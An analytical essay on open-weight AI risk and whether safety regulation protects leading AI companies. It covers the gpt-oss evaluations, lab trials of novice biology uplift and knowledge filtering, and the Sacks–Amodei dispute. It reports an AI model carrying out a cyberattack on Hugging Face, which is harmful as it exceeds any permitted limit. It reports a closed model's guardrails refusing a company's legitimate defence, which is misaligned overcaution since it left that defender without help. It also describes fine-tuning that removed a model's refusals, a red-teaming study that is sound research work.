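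Most advocates of limits expect the worst outcomes in biology, and OpenAI had to consider that risk before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as the attacker. They assumed a group with technical experts and a computing budget in the millions of dollars that could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. After their retraining, the model almost never refused harmful requests and lost no general ability. They then used OpenAI's best methods to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

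To judge the absolute risk, OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model it had placed below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by a single point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two models did about equally well on further tests run with SecureBio. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that even the retrained model did not reach High.

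Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models to judge the marginal risk of releasing it. The retrained version was generally the strongest in biology, and in SecureBio's tests it scored 3 to 5 points above a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could search the web. Before retraining, however, another open model scored close to it on most tests. They concluded that the release would add little risk, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

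OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens its conclusion. But it also designed the test, set the danger level and had an interest in the answer. The conclusion also dates quickly, because OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Casper and colleagues estimated that open models lagged by 6 to 12 months in that period. If that held for biology, an open-weight model of similar ability would have arrived by about the summer of 2026.

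All of these tests took place on computers, but making a virus requires laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of how much AI models help novices in the laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

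Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, but even this could have been chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further in tasks they didn't finish. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

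Opponents of limits can fairly cite this trial. With the filters off, the closed models gave participants roughly the help that an open model of equal ability would give, and that help made little difference. However, so few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also tested only novices, so it can't show what a trained biologist could do with AI. Today's models are also more than a year newer than the ones tested.

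The trial does show why results from computer-based tests need careful interpretation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI answered correctly more than 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. From those numbers alone, one would expect a much bigger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small study comparing K3 with a newer model, Beam. Ten people used each model on a written biology task, with no laboratory work. The mean score was 6.6 for K3 users and 0.4 for Beam users, but one K3 user scored 56, and without that person the K3 mean would have been about 1.1. Beam's developers nevertheless describe the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage over K3.

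Their comparison points to a weakness in marginal risk as a test for release. The joint evaluation in July measured K3 against GLM-5.2. Four months later, K3 was itself the baseline for Beam. If every developer only has to show that its model adds little risk to those already available, open models can become very dangerous in small steps without anyone failing the test. OpenAI avoided this with gpt-oss by also applying an absolute limit.

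An absolute limit works only if every developer near the frontier respects it, because once one has published a dangerous model, the others prevent little harm by withholding theirs. In his July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that the testing he wants would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons because it has as much to lose as anyone.

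### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers could publish a model more safely if it had never learned the dangerous material, because users couldn't easily restore that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a keyword search to find documents that might relate to biological threats, which made up less than a tenth of the total. For one version they removed all of these documents, and for another they used a small AI model to identify and keep some of the harmless ones in the later part of the training data. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

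The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology relevant to weapons but did as well as before on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also tiny by current standards, as K3 has about 400 times as many weights.

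OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the data from several biology sources, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. Halving is much weaker than removal, which may explain the weaker result. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other work that filtering can work for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or general attitudes such as a willingness to be rude. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

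Specialised biology models may be harder to protect. Developers of models trained on DNA and proteins, such as the open-weight Evo 2, also leave out data on dangerous pathogens. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that such models may still contain harmful knowledge that others can recover.

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers and others with good reasons to use it. A developer could train one model for them and another for the public, but two training runs cost far more than one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, explores a cheaper alternative. For each sensitive subject, the researchers added a small block of neurons to every layer of the model. When the model trained on virology, most of the learning took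 place in the virology blocks, and the general weights changed less often or not at all. Deleting those blocks removed most of what the model had learned about virology.

In the most realistic experiment, a model with 800 million weights had separate blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a block worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the model's general ability stayed close to normal. The deleted knowledge was hard to restore by retraining. A method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model only hid it, and retraining brought nearly all of it back. The results held for models of up to 5 billion weights, although larger models still retained more knowledge of the deleted subject than smaller ones.

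Amodei cited this research in July as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used the method in any model it sells and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, as any commercial model must.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which the developer publishes a model without the hazardous part and keeps the complete version for authorised users. If this kind of design works at full scale, a company could safely publish most of a powerful model. The company would still decide who could use the complete version, unless a public body took over that job.

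### Whether openness helps defenders

The signatories of the July letter think openness is a form of protection. CBS News quotes their argument that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They also say that outsiders can study open models, find weaknesses and fix them. They add that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and the models can fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect.

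Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the reverse is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He thinks the effort to produce Covid vaccines showed that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case.

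These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the letter's argument fits software best. When a defender finds a flaw in a program, the developer can send one correction to every user almost for free. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into each person. Open models could therefore help defenders in computing and attackers in biology. Amodei's claim depends on a level of capability that no published trial has demonstrated, though the trial of novices is too old and too small to rule it out.

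Even in computing, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on timing. AISI describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This works only if the closed companies let defenders use their models for security work, and one defender found in July 2026 that they did not allow it.

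That defender was Hugging Face, whose staff turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked their work on the break-in. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning and one of Kapoor's co-authors, told CNBC that the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5 could not detect that the company was defending itself. The staff used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack "very quickly", he said in a report that Formosa Deportiva republished.

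The case supports the signatories' position in two ways. First, keeping the weights private did not stop OpenAI's models from attacking another company. Second, a defender in the middle of an attack got help from an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, after a closed model had refused. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier, so the defender didn't need the best model, only one that would help.

But GLM-5.2 would have helped the attacker just as readily. When AISI tested it and another open model on hacking tasks, their safeguards did little to block them. Anthropic could have solved Hugging Face's problem without publishing any weights, by verifying the company's identity and switching off the guardrails for its security staff. The incident is therefore good evidence that defenders need capable models without heavy restrictions, but weaker evidence that those models must be open to everyone.

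A single case can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that private weights prevent this kind of attack or that defenders can always rely on closed models, but it can't show whether open models help defenders more often than attackers. That would require counting both kinds of case, and the available records would skew the count. Companies like Hugging Face have good reason to publicise a successful defence, while a criminal who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no record with the model's developer.

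## How regulation can protect the companies it regulates

A rule that keeps dangerous weights private could reduce the risk of an attack and also benefit companies that never publish their weights. Economists have studied such side benefits for half a century, in industries from airlines to coal. Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture draw on their work.

David Sacks made that charge in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. In June 2026 he repeated the charge and pointed out how many people now agreed with him, though their agreement doesn't show that it was true. Newcomer's *David Sacks warning about Anthropic* sums up his argument that regulation would turn today's big developers into "government-anointed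 winners" and leave new models almost no chance to compete.

### Where the theory comes from

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and that it mainly serves their interests. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, and in return the industry gives politicians votes and money. The industry tends to win because a few firms each gain a lot, while millions of customers each lose too little to follow the issue. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline into the American market since 1938.

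Stigler also remarked that butter producers would like to suppress margarine. Open-weight models compete in the same way with the closed models that some companies sell access to. He did not think regulation always favours the largest firms, because small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports, for example, small refiners got larger quotas relative to their size than big ones did. An AI law that exempts small developers would also fit his theory.

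Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how rules that serve private interests win public support. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked them because they shut their legal competitors one day a week. The two groups didn't need to cooperate, and politicians could please both while publicly citing only the moral reasons.

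Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) describes an example from the 1970s. Environmentalists and the producers of dirty eastern coal both supported rules that made new American power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Plants had to install them even if they burned cleaner western coal, so they had less reason to switch to it. The environmentalists were sincere, but the rules made cleaning the air more expensive than necessary.

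In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a leading firm gains from a cost it also has to pay if that cost raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a rule adds 10 cents to the leader's cost per unit but much more to its competitors' costs, and the market price rises by 50 cents. The leader then earns an extra 40 cents on every unit it still sells. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the leader to lose money first, and it can work even if every competitor survives. But a rule that costs the leader much more than it costs its rivals will hurt the leader.

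This mechanism works only if the cost rises with sales. A company that must pay $20 million a year regardless of how much it sells has no reason to charge more for the next sale. A fixed cost therefore protects the leader only if it drives competitors out of the market or discourages new ones from entering.

### A compliance cost of $20 million

The $20 million figure is invented to show how a fixed cost affects companies of different sizes. The largest company in the example has annual revenue of $65 billion, which was Anthropic's pace in August 2026, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story that Fortune summarised. The last column adds an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million.

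| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $499 million | 4% | nothing |
| $20 million | 100% | nothing |

Without the exemption, the smallest company would have to spend all its revenue on compliance. The largest would spend $20 million, a tiny share of its revenue, and would have a strong reason to welcome the rule. If the rule kept out a competitor that would have taken 1% of its sales, the largest company would keep $650 million in revenue.

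Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford, especially in AI, where startups often spend investors' money for years before they sell much. A startup with $20 million in revenue and $1 billion from investors could pay $20 million a year for compliance, although it would still be a serious expense. Real compliance costs also tend to grow somewhat with a company's number of models and users, so the burden is less uneven than in the table.

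The exemption removes most of the problem for startups, but it doesn't help a company with $500 million in revenue, whose burden is still about 130 times as heavy as the leader's. Companies of that size may be the leader's most serious potential competitors.

The threshold also makes compliance costs jump at $500 million in revenue. A company that keeps 20 cents of every dollar in revenue as profit before compliance costs would earn just under $100 million on revenue of $499 million. At $500 million, it would have to pay the $20 million compliance cost, so its profit would drop to $80 million, and it would need revenue of about $600 million to get back to where it was. A company just below the threshold might put off growing, move some of its business into a separate firm or sell itself to a larger competitor. A company that doubles its revenue every year would grow from $500 million to $600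 million in about three months, but a slower company could take years.

Lawmakers can reduce the jump by phasing in the duties. If the cost rose evenly from zero at $500 million in revenue to the full $20 million at $1 billion, each extra dollar of revenue would add 4 cents in compliance costs, and a company with a 20% margin would still keep 16 cents of it as profit. Duties are harder to divide than money, since a company either tests a model or doesn't, but lawmakers can require fewer or simpler tests from smaller companies.

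A revenue exemption helps least when a rule demands something that open-weight developers cannot do. For example, a closed developer could comply at little cost with a rule requiring it to be able to withdraw a model after release, but an open-weight developer could not comply at all. A small developer might be exempt, but the strongest open models usually come from well-funded companies that might not be. The capture argument is strongest for this kind of rule, because it would suppress the cheap substitute for closed models without bankrupting any startups through paperwork.

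### The exchange of August 2026

The best-known argument over capture in AI began on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Fortune reports that Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called it hubristic.

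Anthropic's chief communications officer, Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, another employee, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*. Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight" and said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard something similar and believed it.

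The only evidence for the remark is hearsay from people Baker didn't name, and Baker stopped relying on it. Anthropic's employees have an interest in denying it, but nobody has produced a recording or a witness willing to be named. Even if Amodei did say it, he was predicting how the economy would develop, not asking for a law to bring that about.

Baker also argued that putting powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and governments could be more dangerous than distributing it widely, and cited a similar argument by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He blamed Amodei's warnings for public opposition to data centres. The Indian Express (2026) quotes him as saying that Amodei had "lost the argument" about regulation.

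In his answer on X on 15 August, Amodei called the choice between concentrated and widely distributed AI false. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, and compared them with courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

He also said that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. His main example was SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported. He said it completely exempts companies below $500 million, but smaller companies that train frontier models still have some duties under the law. He added that Anthropic wants stricter government tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and that its preferred version of an industry slowdown would restrain only the very best models.

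Amodei did not accept that he had lost. Six months earlier, he wrote, most of the industry had wanted preemption, a federal law displacing state AI laws, with no apparent federal rules to replace them. Now the Trump administration was reportedly planning to test frontier models before release, along with open-weight models as they got closer to the frontier. He supported that plan and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. He blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "crisis of trust" in companies and governments. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that he thought only real achievements, such as curing cancer, would repair it.

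Sacks replied on 17 August that Amodei had not addressed Baker's account of the remark, though he could easily have denied it. According to The Indian Express, he argued that regulation often comes about because rich industry groups persuade governments to write the rules they want, which is close to Stigler's theory. He wrote that a "DMV for AI" would put models in a queue for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits. In his summary, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

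On the podcast that Friday, Sacks called the proposal for a body like FINRA a "Trojan horse" because he expected a voluntary scheme to become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Critics also think such bodies could become cartels.

### Whether a regulator would centralise AI

The cost of frontier training already causes much of the centralisation of AI that Sacks assumes would come from a regulator. A regulator could overrule the few companies able to pay for that training, which might reduce or increase the concentration of power, depending on who controls the regulator.

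Amodei's comparison with courts is weak on the question of independence. Courts protect people without power partly because judges don't owe their jobs to either side and don't need the defendant's help to understand the law. An AI regulator would need the companies' cooperation to test their models, and it would probably recruit many of its experts from them. It could still be independent, but only if its funding, hiring rules and legal powers made it so. Amodei grants that the effect of regulation depends on its content, but it also depends on how the regulator is designed.

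A company's influence over officials can also disappear quickly. According to Fortune's *Anthropic clash with U.S. government* (2026), the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April. The federal government would hardly treat a company that had captured it this way. This shows that Anthropic can't count on controlling whatever regulator it helps to create, though it doesn't rebut Sacks's original charge, which was about state laws, or rule out Anthropic having more influence over a new agency.

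### Food, cars and aircraft

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, agreed with Amodei that the choice was a false one. He repeated a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he noted that California's new law had made this less true. Kahn wrote that food rules may prevent some restaurants from opening, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000. He conceded that big chains probably find compliance easier and have more political influence. He still thought food safety rules left the public better off, and made the same case for licensing drivers and inspecting cars. The car industry is somewhat concentrated, but he did not think regulation was the main reason.

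These examples disprove the claim that regulation always destroys competition, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Thousands of people can afford to open a restaurant, so a city can lose some restaurants to regulation and still have plenty. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so losing two would change the market.

Cars are a better comparison because developing one takes a lot of money. However, a DMV doesn't decide whether a new model of car may go on sale. Amodei has proposed a closer parallel, the agency that certifies aircraft. Aircraft certification has a good safety record, but Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets. Strict regulation and very little competition can therefore coexist for decades, though the example doesn't show that certification creates duopolies, because the enormous cost of developing an airliner probably explains most of the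 concentration.

Aviation regulation also shows the risk of regulatory capture. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee found in 2020 that conflicts of interest in this arrangement had weakened oversight. The harm came from lax enforcement, not from keeping new manufacturers out.

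Kahn also replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. China also requires security assessments for many public chatbots before launch. Those assessments mostly concern political content rather than whether a model could help build a weapon, so Sacks could still be right that China would reject American-style safety tests. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier while waiting for official approval at home.

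### Whether a rule can slow the leaders

Amodei's claim that Anthropic's proposals hurt frontier companies and help challengers is plausible for a rule that delays only the best models. If testing delayed each new frontier model by three months but not other models, the four-to-six-month lag of open-weight models could shrink to between one and three months. The leaders would lose part of the period in which they can charge a premium. If every model had to wait three months, the gap would stay the same, but small companies would suffer more than large ones, because a startup with enough cash for a year would spend a quarter of it waiting.

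The benefit to challengers is probably smaller than this arithmetic suggests. Followers can't copy or distil a model before its release, so holding back a frontier model could slow them too. Its developer could meanwhile keep using it privately to write code and do research.

A harder problem is where to set the threshold for the strictest tests. The rule could apply to whichever models are best at a given time. Challengers would then rarely face those tests, as Amodei promises. But a model six months behind the frontier may be as dangerous as the best model was six months ago, when the rule required strict tests for it. If the threshold is a fixed level of danger, the rule covers every model that reaches it, including open ones, but challengers also have to pass the tests when they get there.

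Amodei's safety argument supports the fixed line, while his competition argument supports the moving one. A moving line makes some sense for hacking, where defenders can use the months after a frontier release to repair software. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because a model that could help start a pandemic doesn't become safe when a better one exists. Anthropic can fairly claim that its proposals exempt weak models, but it can't promise that they will never burden a challenger whose model is as capable as last year's best.

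It was unclear whether the White House's planned tests would cover open models. Benzinga noted earlier reports that the White House had told the big AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt, but Amodei understood that the plan would cover open models near the frontier. Testing only closed models would burden Anthropic and OpenAI more than the developers of open-weight models, the reverse of what the capture argument predicts.

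### Why motive settles very little

Both sides often question each other's motives. Axios quotes Amodei as saying that shielding companies like his from competition "has never been my goal." According to the podcast Today, Explained, the venture capital firm Sacks founded has big investments in SpaceX and xAI, so he also has a financial interest in one of Anthropic's direct competitors.

A rule can be good even if its supporters are self-interested. The chemical company DuPont at first opposed limits on CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. It began supporting international limits in the late 1980s, when it was developing substitutes it could sell at a higher price. The limits helped DuPont's business and also protected the ozone layer. Similarly, if safety tests stopped someone from publishing a model that could help start a pandemic, the tests would be worth having even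 if Anthropic supported them purely for money.

Environmentalists who supported scrubbers found out that a sincerely supported rule can still do harm. Amodei may likewise believe his warnings and still support a law that eliminates useful open models. In Yandle's terms, Anthropic could be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Its employees could hardly tell the two motives apart, because people who believe their company is the safest developer will naturally think that rules in its favour also protect the public.

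Motives still matter when deciding how closely to check a claim. Lawmakers should be more careful with a company's estimate of the danger of its competitors' products than with one from someone with nothing to sell. They should also be careful with startup investors' estimates of the cost of regulation. *The Precautionary Empire*, published by the startup investor Andreessen Horowitz, warns that state AI bills could "lock out the next generation of builders". It compares the bills to the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the rules for American banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

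### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection they edited, that scholars too often inferred capture just because an industry had benefited. Under their standard of proof, someone who alleges capture should explain what the public interest requires, show that the rule has moved away from it and towards what the industry wants, and show that the industry deliberately acted to cause the shift.

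Sacks's charge depends mainly on the last part of this standard. Anthropic certainly lobbies, but he would also have to show that the laws it supports are worse for the public than realistic alternatives. The public interest is hard to define here because it depends on how dangerous open models are, which the two sides dispute. Someone who thinks the danger is small will see almost any limit on these models as a favor to the leading companies.

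Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits but it is still worth having. Sacks's case against having any regulator depends on capture being strong. If it is weak, the sensible response is to repair the rule. Timothy Noah, a columnist at The New Republic, takes roughly this position. The summary at the top of his article, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

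Capture can also work by weakening rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Some of Anthropic's critics accuse it of this. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken or kill strong safety rules in California, New York and the European Union while claiming to support oversight. Sacks and these critics could both be partly right, since a company might oppose the duties that would burden it most and support those that are harder for its rivals. But Sacks has to show that the rules exclude competitors, while the other critics have to show that the rules demand too little of Anthropic.

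To find out whether a rule protects the leading companies, researchers have to separate its effects from other changes in the market. For example, it is easy to blame too much of the fall in new American banks after the financial crisis on the Dodd-Frank Act. Investors founded more than 100 banks a year before the crisis and fewer than two a year between 2009 and 2013. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) that at least three quarters of the decline would have happened without any new regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable.

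Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers clearer evidence of harm to competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. A rule can therefore help the leading companies even if nobody captured it. This short-term effect doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because the study doesn't show that the large suppliers shaped the law to achieve it.

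Similar studies of AI laws could look for companies whose revenue stays just below $500 million, or for developers that keep a model's weights private and can show that they did so because of a legal duty. They could also compare compliance costs at large and small developers, and check whether fewer new developers appear in places with strict rules than in similar places without them. If the leading companies raised their prices after a rule removed an open competitor, that would be particularly strong evidence that the rule protected them.

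Nobody appears to have published a study like this for the AI rules now in force. The main ones are still new. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The market provides weak evidence on both sides. While these rules were in force, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, gained a large share of use on OpenRouter, and Moonshot released K3. Over the same period, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than sevenfold from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Fortune attributes that growth partly to strong demand for the company's coding tools. None of this isolates the effect of a law. The evidence so far doesn't show that AI regulation has protected the leading companies, but it is much too early to conclude that it won't.

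Researchers can study intent and influence before market data is available by comparing what the companies asked for with what lawmakers wrote, and seeing who gained from each change.

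## What the companies have asked lawmakers for

Critics accuse the frontier companies of wanting governments to ban open-weight models, or at least to write safety rules that only a large closed developer could meet. The companies' testimony, letters and policy papers since 2023 are public, so anyone can check these accusations against them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies critics name most often, have asked for quite different things.

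### OpenAI's changing position

According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the May 2023 Senate hearing, Altman told Senator Lindsey Graham that OpenAI had been calling for tools like its own to need a licence. He agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a licence away. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law should cover, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest but that he would prefer one based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He asked Congress not to slow down smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale, though he thought they might still need some rules.

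That exemption is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush open models. But OpenAI gave up nothing by proposing it at the time, because no open-weight model came close to GPT-4. Under Altman's plan, an open-weight developer would have needed a licence once its model became capable enough. Revoking the licence would have achieved little if thousands of people had already downloaded the model, so a cautious agency would have had good reason to refuse to grant it.

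Senator Cory Booker asked Altman at the same hearing whether he worried about corporate concentration. Altman expected many developers but only a few at the very front, and saw both benefits and danger in that. One benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch closely. This part of his testimony best supports the critics, though he did not ask Congress to keep the field small. GeekWire reported that he also wanted the scrutiny to fall mainly on those few companies, including his own.

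When governments drafted laws, OpenAI tended to ask for less regulation. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, arguing that a general-purpose model was not high-risk in itself. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its engineers lived.

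In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. According to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), it offered to cooperate with the federal government in return for regulatory relief. It mainly wanted relief from state laws. In the same submission, OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled and proposed that countries wanting the freest access to American chips should ban Chinese equipment, as well as Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. OpenAI later said it was not asking for restrictions on people who use models like DeepSeek's, but its proposal is still closer to a request for a ban than anything in the Anthropic proposals described below.

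Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, when Republicans controlled it, for a hearing about competition with China. According to Tech Brew (2025), he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". When a senator asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Tech Policy Press). In his written testimony, he said that OpenAI wanted to "open source very capable models". The company released the open-weight gpt-oss three months later.

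OpenAI signed the industry letter on open weights in July 2026. In September it called for mandatory national safety rules, including audits, less than two months after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

The 2023 licensing proposal fits the theory that a leading company wants barriers against competitors, but the later record doesn't fit it well. OpenAI turned against prior approval in 2025, just as DeepSeek and other open-weight developers were becoming serious competitors and a licensing requirement would have been most useful against them. Perhaps OpenAI still wanted licensing but saw no hope of a Republican government requiring it. A simpler reading is that OpenAI has usually preferred light rules for itself, and its 2023 testimony was the exception.

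### Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He asked for tighter control over the supply of advanced chips, compulsory testing and auditing of powerful new models, and money for government scientists to work out how to test them. He did not object to small open models, but warned that the trend towards larger ones was dangerous. He was therefore worried about open weights before Moonshot released its Kimi models, DeepSeek became successful and Anthropic earned most of its revenue.

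Anthropic's first major intervention on a state bill weakened the bill. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 only if legislators removed a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted much of this. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. This supports critics who say Anthropic dilutes safety laws. It gives less support to Sacks's claim that Anthropic is trying to keep out competitors, since a company with that aim would have little reason to cut duties that they would also have to meet.

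Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's second attempt at a frontier AI safety law, on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said the bill would turn into law what it and other frontier companies were already doing, so supporting it required little change. But a rule that mostly copies current practice also does little to keep out smaller competitors, particularly when most of its duties fall on large developers.

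The clearest support for Sacks's complaint about a "state regulatory frenzy" is Anthropic's lobbying in Congress. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes people familiar with the matter as saying that in May 2025 Anthropic lobbied members to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Administration officials were angry, and also complained that Anthropic had hired several people who had worked for President Biden. The lobbying doesn't establish that Anthropic meant to hurt startups, and that would be an odd motive, because the lobbying set the company against the government whose protection it would need.

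### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 11 June 2026, Amodei argues that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can respond. In four years, he writes, models went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic released two policy papers alongside the essay, one on the economy and one on safety. The safety paper, the *Advanced AI Framework*, is the fullest statement of the rules the company wants.

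Anthropic (2026) would apply its proposed rules only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up research in ways that make the other three worse. They would publish their safety plans, release risk assessments every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted reports and the best models would publish its own assessment.

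The paper leaves open how a government should stop a dangerous model. It lists options from fines to a ban on releasing further models, and suggests that an agency might have to go to court to impose them. Anthropic also wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as those Anthropic proposes. Even then, a company that followed the federal rules could face lawsuits under state law.

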